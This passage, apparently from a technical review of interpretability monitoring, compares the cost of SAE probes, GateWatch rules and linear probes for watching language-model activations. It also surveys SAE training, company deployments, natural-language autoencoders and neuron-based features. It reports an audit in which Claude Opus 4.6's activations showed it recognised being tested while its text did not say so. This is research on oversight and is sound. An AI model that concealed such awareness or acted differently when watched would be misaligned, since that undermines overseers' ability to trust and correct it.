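K is the number of features, d the length of the activation and G the number of gates. Each number in the encoder takes two bytes. A rule with four features and four gates needs 4 × 7,176 + 16 = 28,720 bytes, or about 28 kilobytes, almost all of it for encoder rows. The full encoder takes about 113 megabytes.

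Spanioli and David report a 99.98% saving in memory for a single monitor with its own encoder. Monitors on the same layer can share one encoder, so the saving shrinks as their number grows. They also ran 1,000 monitors at once inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The table compares the server's speed and working memory with and without the monitors. Working memory here is the space for attention data from earlier tokens, which limits how many requests a server can handle at once.

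| 1,000 monitors of this kind | What they read | Memory for weights | Speed kept | Working memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 6.8 MB | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Full SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 115 MB | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 26 MB | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Logistic regression on averaged activations | All layers and tokens | 287 MB | 95.8% | 99.3% |
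| SAE probe with selected features | All layers and tokens | 1,541 MB | 66.1% | 72.2% |
| GateWatch | All layers and tokens | 27 MB | 97.1% | 99.8% |

A live service can run any of the three kinds of monitor at one layer, and GateWatch needs only about a quarter of the memory of a shared SAE. Logistic regression on raw activations needs the fewest computing resources and is also more accurate, averaging 83.76% on the 24 tasks. A service that doesn't need readable rules therefore has little reason to choose GateWatch over an ordinary linear probe.

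GateWatch has a clearer advantage over SAE probes when monitors read every layer and token. An SAE probe that takes maximums must store each feature's highest value so far, which takes 439 kilobytes per request. GateWatch needs about one kilobyte because it stores only whether each feature has fired and, for COUNT2, whether it has fired twice. It updates these values as each layer runs, without storing the activations. Logistic regression comes close when it also adds up its score layer by layer.

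Users would notice the difference mainly as delay. At eight requests per second, GateWatch raised the 99th-percentile time per generated token by 5.5%, while the SAE probes with maximums raised it by 95.5%.

These tests measured the use of computing resources, not accuracy. Only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch rules were real, and the others had the same structure with different features. Most of the competing probes had random weights outside layer 20. All the tests used one model and one A100 graphics processor. In a separate check, 14 of 7,014 decisions (0.2%) differed from those of a reference program, probably because rounding moved activations across a threshold.

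### What it costs to train the SAE

These serving costs exclude training the SAEs, which Marks and colleagues describe as a large but one-time cost. Someone else may already have trained SAEs for a popular open model, but a company has to train them for its own model, and possibly again when it trains a new version.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters, to train an SAE. Collecting them for three billion tokens took ten machines with eight graphics processors each about six hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, those 480 processor-hours would cost about $1,440. Goodfire doesn't give the cost of training the SAE.

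Much of the difficulty was engineering. Programs that serve large models split long texts, merge requests from different users and spread each calculation over several processors. Goodfire had to copy the activations out without slowing the model down, then match each one to its token. A simpler setup on the same machines would have taken close to a week.

Even compressed, the activations from that one layer filled about 33 terabytes. GateWatch reads 42 layers, each with its own SAE. Storing activations for all of them at the same scale would take nearly 1,400 terabytes, though the training program could avoid this by using activations as they arrived. By contrast, the Sieve team trained its SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on one graphics processor. A raw activation probe requires no SAE training.

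### What companies use

Ember let customers use SAE features without doing any training themselves. When it launched, Goodfire listed Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the organizations using it. In the talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025), a member of Goodfire's staff, demonstrated a program that monitored features related to drinks and consumer brands and changed the model's instructions instead of its activations. When a reply about what to drink with pizza turned to soft drinks, the program inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, and the rest of the reply did so. The demonstration didn't show what the model would have written without the instruction.

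Goodfire withdrew its SAE demo and the API behind it in February 2026, according to a note added to the talk's write-up. The note gives no reason. The company was still publishing SAE research that month. On February 25 it published work in which it trained an SAE on Kimi K2's activations and used the features to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

The Google and Anthropic probes described earlier do not need an SAE. Spanioli and David note that the companies have explored using such probes in systems open to the public. Rakuten's detector for personal information is the clearest documented case of SAE features in a live service.

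Anthropic also uses tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company now runs monitors based on these tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey explains that the company wants to read activations because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more.

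*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of features. One language model writes a description of the activation, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the two models for rebuilding the original activation closely. It doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

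They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The audit revealed cases where the model's activations indicated it was being tested, but its text didn't mention this. A person with an SAE would have to find and interpret a suitable feature to learn the same thing.

Descriptions take far more compute than features, because a copy of the monitored model has to write them. If each description had 50 tokens, describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would mean generating 50,000 more. That may be acceptable in an audit, but a live service could probably describe only a few tokens, perhaps ones flagged by a probe that needs little compute.

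Large companies have shifted their research priorities in the same practical direction. Lindsey describes a move from fully explaining models toward safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one of the influences on that change was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested. Work on SAEs continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, introduced a variant called the turn-averaged SAE.

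### Neurons as ready-made features

A developer might be able to get readable features from the model's own neurons, without training anything. The feed-forward step in each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation a and a fixed output vector w, and it adds a × w to the residual stream. An SAE feature also has an activation and a fixed output direction. Unlike SAE features, neurons are already part of the model, so their activations need no extra computation and there is no reconstruction error.

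Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence and could study neurons directly, though Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found neurons to be sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

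Some of the apparent confusion may come from labeling neurons only by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but its automatic label doesn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

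In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons as detectors and as steering directions. They chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them and their effects on the output, without using labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons would therefore be useful where nobody has trained an SAE.

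Marks and colleagues had much less success with neurons, and abandoned a neuron-based version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of them. They also removed the neurons that contributed most to recognizing gender, which they identified from the balanced test data. In Gemma, this lowered accuracy for the worst group from 18.2% to 5.6%, because the same neurons helped to recognize professions. However, they used "neuron" for any single number in the model's activations, including the residual stream. The newer studies concern only the hidden units of the feed-forward step, so the results don't directly conflict.

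Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are sparse enough to explain a model's behavior. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss is allowed to rise by the same amount. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An SAE often represents a token at one layer with 50 or 100 features. The number of neurons needed matters more for explaining a whole reply than for a monitor that reads a handful of them.
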